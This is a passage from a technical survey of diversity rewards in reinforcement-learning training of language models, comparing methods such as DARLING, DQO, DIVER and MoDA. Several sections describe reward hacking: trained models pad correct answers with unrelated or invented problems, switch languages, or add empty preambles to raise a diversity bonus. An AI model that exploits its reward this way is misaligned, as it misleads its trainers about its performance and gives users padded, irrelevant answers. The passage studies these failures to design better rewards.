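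They embedded the responses with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, clustered them by density, and compared G2RPO with GRPO on two models:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Correct clusters per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 52.1% | 38.7% | 2.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 60.4% | 46.7% | 1.97 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | G2RPO | 61.8% | 48.9% | 6.40 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | None | 13.8% | 9.2% | 3.36 |
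| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | 45.9% | 37.5% | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | G2RPO | 53.8% | 40.3% | 10.25 |

Accuracy improved in all four comparisons with GRPO, though the AIME tests are small. The cluster counts are harder to interpret because the reward used the same kind of clusters. The average was 10.25 correct clusters among 16 responses, and it seems unlikely that the model solves a typical problem in about ten different ways, so differences in wording probably account for part of the increase. Unless the code raised MiniLM's default limit on input length, the clusters may also reflect how solutions begin more than which method they use.

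## Combining diversity with quality, and how models exploit the bonus

A diversity bonus can make a weak response outscore a good one. How easily this happens depends on how the trainer combines the bonus with the quality score. The trainer can add the two, multiply them, or use a gate, which gives the bonus only to responses whose quality reaches a threshold.

Suppose a group contains a good but common response, with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.2, and a weak but unusual one, with a quality of 0.5 and a diversity of 0.9.

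| Rule | Good, common | Weak, unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Quality + diversity | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Quality × diversity | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Quality, plus diversity if quality is at least 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Adding and multiplying both favour the weak response. Its quality is 0.4 lower and its diversity 0.7 higher, so it wins under addition unless the weight on diversity is below 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. It wins under multiplication because it has 0.56 times the quality but 4.5 times the diversity. The gate reverses the order because the weak response's quality of 0.5 earns no bonus.

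However, a gate only enforces a minimum standard. A response with a quality of 0.7 and a diversity of 0.9 would get a reward of 1.6 and easily beat the good, common one. The reward also jumps at the threshold. At a diversity of 0.9, raising the quality from 0.69 to 0.70 raises the reward from 0.69 to 1.60, so a little noise in the quality score can determine the update.

### Negative quality scores

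Multiplication has a further problem when quality scores can be negative. Trainers usually fit a reward model to pairs of responses, using a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and every response to a hard prompt may score below zero.

Multiplying quality by diversity can reward repetition when quality scores are negative. Suppose four responses each have a quality of −1, and three of them are the same. DARLING's diversity score is the share of the other responses outside a response's cluster, so each copy gets 1/3 and the different response gets 1. The products are −0.33 for each copy and −1 for the different response, which give GRPO advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. Multiplication can also reverse the quality ranking. A response with a quality of −2 and a diversity of 0.1 gets −0.2, while a better one with a quality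 of −1 and a diversity of 0.9 gets −0.9.

A trainer can avoid this by adding a constant that makes all quality scores positive, but the size of the constant matters. If the trainer adds 10 to both quality scores in the first example, the products become 2.18 and 9.45. The relative difference in quality is now so small that diversity accounts for nearly all of the difference between the products. Adding the diversity score to the quality score, instead of multiplying them, avoids this problem because a constant shift cancels in the advantage.

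### DARLING's comparison of sums and products

Li and colleagues compared the two rules while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended prompts. ArenaHard v2.0 in the table is a set of difficult user requests, and a language model judges the responses by comparing them.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval win rate, unadjusted | ArenaHard, creative writing | ArenaHard, hard prompts | Distinct answers, NoveltyBench |
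|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 2.08 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.2% | 60.8% | 69.2% | 32.7% | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity | 55.2% | 65.3% | 68.8% | 31.1% | 5.49 |

Both rules restored the number of distinct answers, and the differences between the two rules are small. The product's lead on AlpacaEval shrinks from 4.5 points to 2.0 after the adjustment for length, so longer answers probably account for part of that lead. The ArenaHard differences are within the margins of error of 2 to 4 points. On the hard prompts, both rules scored slightly below training on quality alone.

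Li and colleagues chose to multiply the quality and diversity scores rather than add them, mainly for convenience, because a sum needs a weight and scores on similar scales. To compare the two methods, they standardised both scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, presumably only for the sum. Multiplying standardised scores would have given a poor, common response with −1 on both a reward of +1, the same as a good, rare response with +1 on both.

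### A correct answer followed by irrelevant text

All three rules assume that the quality score covers the same text as the diversity score. This assumption failed in an early version of DQO, which rewards the volume that a group's embeddings span. Chen and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K and added the diversity bonus to the score from a checker that graded only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text.

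In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins, and the task is to find her total number of coins. The model subtracted 30 from 70, added the result to 70 and wrote the correct answer, 110, after the required marker "####". It then went on to a multiple-choice question about the last digit of 5¹ + 5² + … + 5²⁰⁰⁵ and started to solve it.

Training reinforces padding with unrelated text because the padding earns a larger diversity bonus. Suppose four correct solutions have the same embedding, and one of them adds an unrelated passage of equal length whose embedding is at right angles to the solution's. If the embedding model averages the two parts, the padded response is 45° from the others, at a cosine distance of 0.29. With DQO's weight α at 1, it gets a bonus of 0.49, while the others each get 0.26. All four answers are correct, so their rewards differ only in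 the bonus, and GRPO gives the padded response an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

Padding also persists once it is common. If three responses add different unrelated passages and the fourth stops after its answer, each padded response gets a bonus of 0.52 and the plain one gets 0.41, so the plain response has a negative advantage.

The setup allowed this because responses could be up to 256 tokens long, roughly the length that DQO's embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, processes by default. The embedding model would therefore process most of the text added after a short solution.

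Multiplying the diversity bonus by the checker's score, or gating the bonus on that score, would not have helped, because the checker gives the padded response a full score of 1. The response would pass any gate and keep its whole bonus under multiplication.

DARLING's experiments in mathematics show that a model can exploit a diversity bonus even when wrong answers earn nothing. Li and colleagues tested their simpler diversity measure, based on four-word sequences that responses did not share, and multiplied it by a correctness score of 0 or 1. The model still raised its diversity score by writing in other languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved an average of 22.5% of problems in one attempt across four benchmarks, slightly fewer than after plain GRPO.

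### Why similarity to the prompt was not enough

Chen and colleagues next tried multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the response and the prompt, so that off-topic responses would earn a smaller diversity bonus.

The model then added text that resembled the prompt. In one problem, the task was to find the total hours Bobby spent on lunches and breaks over five days. After the correct answer, 5, the model made up a problem about Bobby's dog, which is on a diet and needs a two-minute walk after each meal. It solved this problem too and wrote "#### 14".

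The weighting failed because an embedding measures whether two texts are about similar things. A new story about Bobby with some arithmetic in it is similar to the original, and the other responses are unlikely to contain it, so the model could keep both factors high without helping the user.

A stricter format would block this trick. The training code could discard everything after the first marked answer before computing the embedding, or give no reward to a response that continues past that answer. But the model could still put the irrelevant text before the answer, where a checker that reads only the answer would ignore it.

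### What a reward model catches and misses

Chen and colleagues solved the problem by replacing the checker with a reward model that reads the whole response. A second question after the answer lowers the score for the entire text, so the model can no longer earn the quality reward first and the diversity reward separately. They report that this exploit did not occur with the reward model.

However, the penalty prevents padding only if it is larger than the gain. In the example with one padded response, the padding gives that response a lead of about 0.22, so the reward model must lower its score by more than 0.22 when α is 1, and by more than 0.45 when α is 2.

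DQO's results on GSM8K show that giving diversity too much weight can reduce accuracy even with a reward model. At α = 2, lowering the weight of the identity matrix from 1 to 0.1, as in the earlier test on Dolly, reduced single-attempt accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%. Accuracy with ten attempts fell only from 92.7% to 91.3%, still above plain GRPO's 87.9%, so a test based on ten attempts would have missed most of the decline.

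A weak reward model would also let through text that only appears to be good, such as polite introductions, extra explanations or on-topic remarks that add nothing. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, had this problem. Its reward model tends to give long responses higher scores, even when a short one would do. During training, GLM-4-9B began to add needless preambles starting with phrases such as "As a model". Removing them raised its quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30. The model scored 4.14 before training, so the preambles explain less than half of the loss.

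Reward models also aren't a convenient solution for mathematics, where trainers prefer checkers because checkers are simple and hard to fool about the answer itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say checker-based rewards are inherently open to this kind of exploitation when combined with other objectives. That claim may be too strong, since other methods have combined a checker with a diversity bonus and improved accuracy.

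### Paying only correct responses

One of these is DIVER, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, developed for mathematics. They are a different team from the one behind *Rewarding the Rare*. DIVER doesn't use embeddings. It measures either how few word sequences a response shares with the rest of its group, or what share of its formulas appear in no other response. The reward is

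r′ᵢ = rᵢ + λ · min(bᵢ, 0.65) if the response is correct, and r′ᵢ = rᵢ otherwise

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and bᵢ is the diversity score. The weight λ is 0.1 and shrinks during training. The bonus is therefore at most 0.065, and a correct response always earns more than a wrong one.

Restricting the bonus to correct responses was essential. Hu and colleagues compared this rule with giving the bonus to all responses or only to wrong ones. In both alternatives, responses became much longer and test accuracy dropped sharply, because long responses earned larger diversity bonuses. When all responses could earn the bonus, a length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor because the bonus still did not depend on correctness.

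The cap stops the model from gaining by pushing diversity above 0.65, but it is a limited safeguard. When all responses in a group are correct, GRPO's scaling cancels λ, as it does any other weight, so reducing λ later in training makes no difference for that group.

Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that the bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged. They define the bonus for each token as the change in diversity it causes, so the bonuses add up to the diversity of the finished response. This technique preserves the best policies only if that sum is the same for every finished response, but here it varies with the response's diversity. With λ at 0.1, two correct responses with diversities of 0.2 and 0.6 earn 1.02 and 1.06 instead of 1 each. The highest-scoring responses are still correct because the bonus is small and goes only to correct responses, not because of the theorem.

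DIVER's training results are good, but they are not clear evidence that more diversity caused them. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks. "Looser clipping" means GRPO with a higher limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability. DIVER also uses this higher limit. Entropy-RL is meant to keep the model's next-token predictions uncertain, and Pass@k Training rewards success across several attempts.

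| Method | Wording diversity | Formula diversity | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with looser clipping | 0.805 | 0.575 | 40.7% | 57.4% |
| Entropy-RL | 0.549 | 0.294 | 41.8% | 58.0% |
| Pass@k Training | 0.441 | 0.200 | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| DIVER | 0.702 | 0.477 | 43.1% | 60.8% |

DIVER was the most accurate, but GRPO with looser clipping was more diverse on both measures. Much of GRPO's extra diversity may have come from incorrect responses, which DIVER's bonus does not reward. DIVER's average wording diversity was also above the cap of 0.65. If it was similarly high during training, many correct responses would have earned the same maximum bonus, so the bonus could not have distinguished between them.

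Even when only correct responses earn the diversity bonus, a model can raise it by padding them, as the experiments with DQO and four-word sequences show. DIVER seems to have avoided severe padding. Hu and colleagues tried measuring diversity on only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens, which would keep later padding from raising the bonus, but accuracy was highest when they used the whole response.

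### MoDA's quality gate

Open-ended prompts have no correct answer to check, so MoDA uses a quality threshold. It calculates the threshold from the reward model's scores for the starting model's five reference responses to the prompt:

τ = s_min + a · (s_max − s_mean)

where s_min, s_mean and s_max are the lowest, average and highest of the five scores, and a sets how far the threshold lies above the lowest score.

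Suppose the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a is 0.5. The threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. On a harder prompt with scores of −6, −5, −4, −3 and −2, the threshold is −5. It therefore works with negative scores and adapts to what the starting model can do. But in both cases the threshold is below the starting model's average, and four of the five original responses would pass. If the starting model handles a prompt badly, a bad response can still earn the full bonus.

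Quality also has an effect apart from the gate. Each response gets a quality reward of

μ · tanh((s − τ)/σ)

where s is its score, μ sets the maximum size of the reward, and σ depends on how far the average reference score lies above the lowest. The tanh function levels off, so scoring far above the threshold adds little. If μ is 1, the entire range of the quality reward is 2, and at MoDA's diversity weight of 100, a difference of only 0.04 in cosine distance outweighs it. Once responses have passed the gate, diversity has far more influence than quality.

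The gate matters most when the diversity weight is high. *Forty Shades of Blue* compares it with plain addition using Qwen3-8B. The table gives average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, with and without a role number in the prompt, and the mean cosine distance between responses on Infinite-Chat.

| Rule | Accuracy without role | Accuracy with role | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
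| Addition, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Addition, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gate, weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

When the diversity bonus was added to the quality reward, raising its weight from 1 to 10 made the responses almost unrelated, and accuracy collapsed when the prompt contained a role number. Accuracy without a role number stayed above the untrained model's 62.9%, so an ordinary test without role numbers would not have revealed the failure. At a weight of 100, a poor response at a cosine distance of 1 from its neighbours earns no bonus under the gate, but with addition it earns a bonus of 50, far more than the quality reward can subtract.

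The paper concludes that the gate makes training less sensitive to the weight. This is plausible, but the ablation includes the gate at only one weight. The gate also increases distance only modestly over the mildest form of addition, although it clearly improves accuracy.

### Penalties for length, language and format

MoDA also subtracts penalties for long responses, the wrong language, and formatting errors such as mentioning the role number. Responses can differ from one another in these ways, and a reward model may not penalize them. Each penalty works only if it is large enough, and only against the behaviour the trainer anticipated.

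The length penalty starts at 512 tokens, so it cannot stop GLM from adding a preamble to an answer that should take one sentence when the whole reply is still much shorter than that. A limit that depends on the prompt would help, and *Forty Shades of Blue* suggests this as future work.

The language penalty has a weight of 0.1 for Qwen and Llama. If a response in the wrong language passes the gate, increasing its nearest-neighbour distance by 0.01 adds 0.5 to its bonus, which would outweigh a penalty of 0.1. For these models, the reward model presumably scored such responses low enough for the gate to exclude them. GLM has a heavier penalty, with a weight listed as 100 in the text but 10 in the table of settings.

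### Diversity in the loss instead of the reward

In one study of protein design, embedding diversity worked well only when it was not part of the reward. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a model, *ProteinZero*, to write amino-acid sequences that fold into a given three-dimensional shape. The reward combined an estimate of the protein's stability with a measure of how closely its predicted structure matched the target.

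ProteinZero adds diversity to the training loss as a regulariser, a term that shapes the model directly without affecting any sequence's reward:

loss = GRPO loss + 0.1 · KL − 0.05 · (1 − c)

Here c is the average cosine between pairs of sequence embeddings in a batch. The code computes each embedding by averaging the activations of the model's last layer over the sequence and scaling the result to length 1. Because the embeddings come from the model itself, the regulariser has a gradient with respect to the model's weights, unlike a diversity reward.

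Wang and colleagues counted a design as successful if its predicted structure was within 2 ångströms of the target and a physics-based program predicted that it was stable.

| Use of diversity | Success, up to 150 amino acids | Success, 150 to 300 amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 84.5% | 86.4% |
| None | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| Embedding regulariser | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| Embedding diversity as reward | 78.7% | 81.7% |
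| Sequence differences as reward | 74.6% | 80.3% |

With either kind of diversity in the reward, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The regulariser barely reduced performance, and it raised the average share of positions at which two sequences differ from 0.268 to 0.306 for short proteins and from 0.281 to 0.331 for longer ones.

A likely reason is that, with the regulariser, the advantage still ranks sequences only by structure and stability, while a separate term mildly encourages diversity. When diversity is part of the reward, an unusual but unstable sequence can rank above a stable one, and GRPO then makes the unstable sequence more likely.

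The result may not carry over to text, because a few wrong amino acids can ruin a protein, while a story can change in many ways and remain good. Wang and colleagues also appear to have added the diversity reward without a gate, so the comparison is weak evidence about gated methods such as MoDA.

A model could also exploit a regulariser by spreading its embeddings apart without changing what it writes, because the embeddings come from the model being trained. In ProteinZero, Wang and colleagues measured sequence diversity without embeddings and found that it increased. A similar test on text would need a measure of meaning that does not depend on the model's own activations.

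## How well embedding measures track real differences

A diversity score can rise because the model gives more kinds of answer, divides its responses more evenly among the same kinds, or chooses kinds that differ more from one another. Andy Stirling named these components variety, balance and disparity in a 2007 framework for studying diversity in science, technology and society. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) applies the framework to language research and finds that the field's measures are highly specialised and its terms inconsistent.

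### Variety, balance and disparity

Suppose a model writes eight responses to the wallet prompt. Responses of the same kind have identical embeddings, and all the kinds are equally far apart. The table compares three measures from earlier with graph entropy, which depends on how evenly each response's distances to the others are distributed. Dividing the distance dᵢⱼ by the sum of response i's distances gives a share fᵢⱼ, and

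graph entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ

| Kinds of response | Distance between kinds | Mean pairwise distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi score | Graph entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (4 + 4) | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0 | 1.65 | 11.1 |
| Four (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0 | 2.56 | 14.3 |
| Four (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 2.08 | 11.3 |
| Two (4 + 4) | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0 | 1.84 | 11.1 |

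Going from two equally common kinds to four raises variety. A group of eight items split 5, 1, 1, 1 among four kinds has the same variety as one split 2, 2, 2, 2, but less balance. Increasing the distance between two kinds from 0.4 to 0.6 raises only disparity.

For two kinds of response at a distance of 0.4, the mean pairwise distance is 0.23. It rises to 0.34 if the number of kinds doubles or if the distance between the two kinds grows to 0.6, so a trainer who sees only this rise can't tell which change occurred. The nearest-neighbour distance stays at 0 when the number of kinds doubles, because every response still has a copy, and it rises when the group becomes less balanced. Graph entropy does not change when the distance grows from 0.4 to 0.6, because multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the shares unchanged.

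Some measures are designed to leave out disparity. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) used one such measure, region entropy, alongside four distance-based measures to assess pools of 150 ideas. Region entropy is the entropy of the k-means clusters' shares of the embeddings, divided by the logarithm of the number of clusters. With four possible clusters, the groups in the table would score 0.50, 1.00, 0.77 and 0.50.

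### A benchmark for 21 measures

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested which measures respond to which component. Their benchmark, EmbDivBench, changes one component at a time across five sets of 10,000 items:

- For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50 in steps of 10, and each category has the same number of items.
- For balance, there are always 50 categories. The most even set divides the items equally, while in the most uneven one a single category has half of them and the next four have another 30%.
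- For disparity, 50 equal categories come from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 broader groups. With only 10 groups, many of the categories are closely related.

Su and colleagues repeated each test with five random seeds. They scored each measure by the rank correlation between its ordering of the five sets and the true ordering, where 1 means the two match exactly and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

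The tests used simulated data and sentences from Wikipedia. The simulated data are random points arranged in clusters in a 384-dimensional space. The Wikipedia sentences have topics such as anthropology as their categories and domains such as the humanities as their broader groups. The researchers embedded the sentences with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which MoDA and DQO also use. One researcher checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% were not about their assigned topic.

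No measure isolated a single component, which Su and colleagues defined as having a correlation of at least 0.9 with that component and between −0.2 and 0.2 with the other two. On simulated data, six measures had correlations of at least 0.9 with all three components, with little variation between seeds, but none did so on text. The table shows the best measure on text from each of four families, with its correlation averaged over the three components.

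| Family | Best measure | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | Graph entropy | 0.88 |
| Geometry-based | Cluster inertia | 0.85 |
| Distance-based | Chamfer distance | 0.82 |
| Distribution-based | Vendi score | 0.77 |

Chamfer distance is another name for the mean nearest-neighbour distance. Cluster inertia is the sum of the squared distances between each item and the centre of its cluster, after k-means has divided the items into 200 clusters.

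Mean pairwise distance was one of the six good measures on simulated data, but its average correlation fell by about half on text, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The same result applies to the spread around the centre, 1 − ‖m‖², because it ranks sets of the same size in the same order as mean pairwise distance does.

EmbDivBench also includes Span (Centroid), which takes the 90th percentile of the distances from the centre instead of their average, so it can rank sets differently from the mean pairwise distance. On 10,000 items, it took about a hundredth as long to compute as the mean pairwise distance. That saving hardly matters for a group of eight responses, and the 90th percentile would then depend on only the two most distant ones.

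The results also changed with the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance tracked variety and balance poorly with MiniLM and reasonably well with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With E5-Mistral, it tracked balance well but variety poorly. Graph entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM but 0.50 with Qwen3. Su and colleagues recommend measuring disparity by the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the items. This length had an average correlation with disparity of 0.70 across the three embedding models, compared with 0.61 for graph entropy.

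### From 10,000 sentences to eight responses

EmbDivBench ranks large collections of short sentences, while a diversity reward compares a few long responses to one prompt. Su and colleagues did not test paragraphs or longer texts. The topics in their collections are also much further apart than most answers to one question, since a collection can contain sentences about both prisons and tea culture.

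Eight responses also reveal little about the number of modes a model has. If the modes are equally likely, a group of eight responses would include an average of 5.7 modes from a model with 10, 7.3 from a model with 40, and 7.5 from a model with 50. Even with a perfect measure, an increase from 40 to 50 would therefore be hard to detect in a single group, though averages over thousands of prompts could reveal it.

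The nearest-neighbour distance may have succeeded partly because of the size of the sets. When the number of categories rises from 10 to 50, each category has 200 sentences instead of 1,000, so a typical sentence probably has a more distant nearest neighbour. The distance doesn't increase this way in a group of eight with several exact copies, as the example with two and four kinds shows.

Graph entropy, the best measure on text, would make a poor reward on its own. Eight paraphrases that are all 0.01 apart score 8 ln 7, or about 15.6, the highest possible for a group of eight, and so do eight different ideas that are all 0.8 apart. EmbDivBench doesn't expose this weakness, because its sets of categories never shrink towards a single point.

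*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested measures on sets of ten responses, which is much closer to the size of a training group. The sets came from an earlier study in which people rated the diversity of story endings, dialogue replies and short completions. The paper's proposed measure, also called PLDiv, sums the squared lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree and divides by four. It followed the human ratings well for replies and short completions but less well for stories.

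Repeated answers seem to explain the difference. In the story task, 58.1% of the sets contained exact duplicates, and people's ratings depended strongly on the number of unique responses. PLDiv ignores copies, because a copy adds only a link of length 0. It does not measure balance, so it would give the 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 and 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 groups the same score. The Vendi score is more sensitive to copies. PLDiv agreed better with the ratings when Ba and colleagues removed the duplicates.

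They also tested long mathematical solutions. For each of 90 problems, most of them from olympiads, they took two correct solutions and gradually replaced the steps of one with paraphrases of the other's, until both followed the same path. The Vendi score fell by only 4.2% on average, although it fell on 88 of the 90 problems. That consistency is encouraging for a reward, since GRPO's scaling can enlarge a small gap, but differences in length or wording could easily hide a change of that size.

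A second version of PLDiv, which detects loops in the data, fell by 59.5%. The test suits it well because two solutions that start from the same question and reach the same final answer by different steps form a loop. However, this version needs an embedding for each step, so it can't detect these loops when a reward represents a whole solution by one vector.

### Agreement with human judgments

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from those behind DQO and DRA-GRPO, compared embedding measures with the judgments of five experts. Groups of AI agents discussed 20 research topics and wrote proposals, and the experts then made pairwise comparisons of the proposals' diversity. The Vendi score agreed with the experts in 87% of comparisons, a distance-to-centre measure in 82%, and the mean pairwise distance in 81%, compared with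 the 50% expected from guessing.

The distance-to-centre measure, 1 minus the average cosine between each proposal and the centre, is the spherical variance. It should rank sets of equal size in the same order as mean pairwise distance, so the one-point difference between the two measures probably comes from details such as scaling or set size. The Vendi score's lead of five or six points could be real, and it is consistent with the EmbDivBench results.

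Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, found a problem that such agreement rates can't reveal. They asked 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each. In two further conditions, GPT-4o answered as a different person in each session, either a well-known fitness entrepreneur or a randomly chosen ordinary person.

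Deng and colleagues measured diversity without embeddings. A language model gave each idea one label for its area of fitness, one for the psychological need it serves and one for the form of the product. The 28 possible labels allow 810 combinations.

| Source of ideas | Labels used | Combinations used |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 208 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 89 |
| GPT-4o as entrepreneurs | 27 | 164 |
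| GPT-4o as ordinary people | 27 | 208 |

Embedding measures ranked the conditions in the same order as the label-based measures did, but the standardised gap between people and ordinary GPT-4o was roughly two to three times as large on the embedding measures.

Deng and colleagues say that wording distorts embedding measures of how diverse ideas are. Two people both suggested eating more fruit but worded it differently, and their ideas had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. GPT-4o described a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope in similar language, with sensors, tracking and an app, and those ideas had a similarity of 0.71. People's varied writing therefore makes their ideas look more diverse, and the model's uniform style makes its ideas look more alike.

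The labels also have limits. The kettlebell and the jump rope would probably differ only in the area of fitness, so the labels might also make them look fairly similar. When Deng and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of ten people, with 100 ideas in each sample, the samples used 26.3 of the 28 labels on average. Because this count is so close to its maximum, it may understate how far people are ahead.

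These findings are consistent with the experts' 87% agreement. The experts judged only which of two sets was more diverse, while Deng and colleagues also measured how large the gap was. A measure can rank sets correctly and still exaggerate the difference between them. Language models also wrote all the research proposals in a fixed format that included a title, a hypothesis and a method, so differences in writing style were less likely to distort the measures than in a comparison between people and a model.

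Both situations arise in training. The responses in one group come from the same model, so they tend to share a style. Comparing a model before and after training can be more like comparing people with GPT-4o, because training may change how the model writes. If it does, an embedding measure could exaggerate a gain in the diversity of ideas, even when the gain is real.

### Embedding distance against a classifier in training

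Training is a harder test of a measure than a fixed dataset, because the model learns to write whatever raises the score. Albalak and colleagues ran such a test by comparing DGRPO, which rewards embedding distance, with DARLING, which relies on a classifier. They used each method to train Qwen3-8B on the same 21,075 open-ended prompts, with eight responses per prompt.

The evaluation used different models from the training. DGRPO's distances came from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B in training and from a model by the company Jina in testing. Qwen3-235B judged quality on six general criteria, such as coherence and clarity, plus one to three criteria written for the particular prompt.

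Albalak and colleagues also used a stricter count. They removed responses whose quality was too low or whose embedding was too close to any of 64 responses from the untrained model, then counted the distinct responses that were left. "Deviation" in the table means that the training reward also included distance from the untrained model's responses.

| Training | Vendi score | Distinct responses | Distinct after filtering |
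|---|---|---|---|
| DGRPO | 4.36 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | 2.17 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| DGRPO with deviation | 5.98 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING with deviation | 3.02 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative Priming | 5.39 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| Creative Priming with deviation | 6.12 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Without the deviation reward, DGRPO beat DARLING on Vendi score, number of distinct responses, and number of distinct responses left after filtering for quality, even though the NoveltyBench classifier that counted distinct responses was trained on the same labels as DARLING's. With the deviation reward, DGRPO still had the higher Vendi score and more distinct responses, but DARLING had more than twice as many after filtering. DARLING's quality score was 88.4, compared with 77.3 for DGRPO, so more of its responses could pass the quality threshold. Adding the deviation reward raised DGRPO's Vendi score and the mean distance,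 but not its number of distinct responses.

The comparison doesn't isolate the diversity measure, because the two methods also treated quality differently. DGRPO passed the reward model's score r through a gate, 1/(1 + exp(−(r + 5))), which is already 0.993 at a score of 0. Higher scores therefore added almost nothing to the reward, and differences in reward among good responses came mostly from diversity. DARLING multiplied diversity by the raw score, which has no upper limit. Raising a response's score from 10 to 20 would double its reward under DARLING but barely change it under DGRPO.

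This difference alone could explain why DGRPO gained more diversity and DARLING more quality. DARLING also trained for longer. A fair test of embeddings against a classifier would keep the quality score and training settings the same and change only the diversity term.

Style may also explain part of DARLING's filtered count. Its responses were long and heavily formatted, and its use of function words such as "the" and "of" shifted further from the untrained model's than the other methods' did. The filter measures novelty by embedding distance, so a familiar idea in an unfamiliar format could pass it.

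Albalak and colleagues' method, Creative Priming, also uses embedding distance, but it trains only a second model, which writes hints, and leaves the model that answers the user unchanged. One hint was to focus on a single object that shouldn't exist in the story's era. The reward for a hint depends on the distances between responses, the quality of those responses, a rating of the hint and the hint's distance from other hints.

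Without the deviation reward, Creative Priming produced nearly three times as many distinct responses after filtering as DGRPO, and its style stayed closest to the untrained model's. One plausible reason is that the answering model can't learn to exploit the embeddings by writing tersely or strangely, although a hint could still ask for an odd style. Creative Priming also had more data to learn from, since it sampled eight responses for each of eight hints. But DGRPO with deviation produced lower-quality responses and fewer distinct ones when it used groups of 64, so the number of responses alone doesn't explain the gap.

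The hints also worked with models that were not used in the training. Hints from the version trained for deviation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's number of distinct responses from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64 and its quality score from 90.2 to 94.3.

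## Why spread does not guarantee useful coverage

A user who asks for several answers wants the useful ones to be among them. Distances between embeddings can't show whether useful answers are missing, because they depend only on the responses the model wrote.

Coverage starts from a list of valid, useful modes. Let C be that list and p_c the probability that the model's next response belongs to mode c. For a chosen minimum probability t,

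coverage = (number of modes in C with p_c ≥ t) / |C|

A version without a threshold is the share of the list that k responses contain on average:

(1/|C|) · Σ_c [1 − (1 − p_c)ᵏ]

Suppose the list for the wallet prompt has four entries: Amazon, eBay, Fossil and Coach. One group of four responses names only Amazon, in an English sentence, a Spanish sentence, a rhyme and a table row. A second group uses the same short sentence four times but names a different shop each time. Say the cosine distance is 0.5 between every pair in the first group and 0.1 between every pair in the second.

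| Group | Spread | Nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi score | Listed modes present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in four styles | 0.375 | 0.5 | 2.93 | 1 of 4 |
| Four shops in one style | 0.075 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 4 of 4 |

All three embedding measures favour the first group. Nearest-neighbour distance could separate copies from variety in the earlier example of groups A and B, but it fails here too. A quality gate doesn't help either, because Amazon is a good suggestion in any style. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can satisfy diversity terms based on surface text by rewording a few strategies.

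Spread can also come from bad answers. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with several methods. One of these, DQO, rewards a group of responses for the volume their embeddings span. They measured the mean cosine distance between eight responses per problem using BGE-M3, a different embedding model from the one in DQO's reward. The table shows their results averaged over six benchmarks.

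| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | Distance, all responses | Distance, correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None | 20.9% | 44.2% | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| 0.5B | GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| 0.5B | DQO | 14.7% | 29.8% | 0.457 | 0.053 |
| 1.5B | None | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.076 | 0.057 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| 1.5B | DQO | 33.0% | 56.4% | 0.206 | 0.131 |

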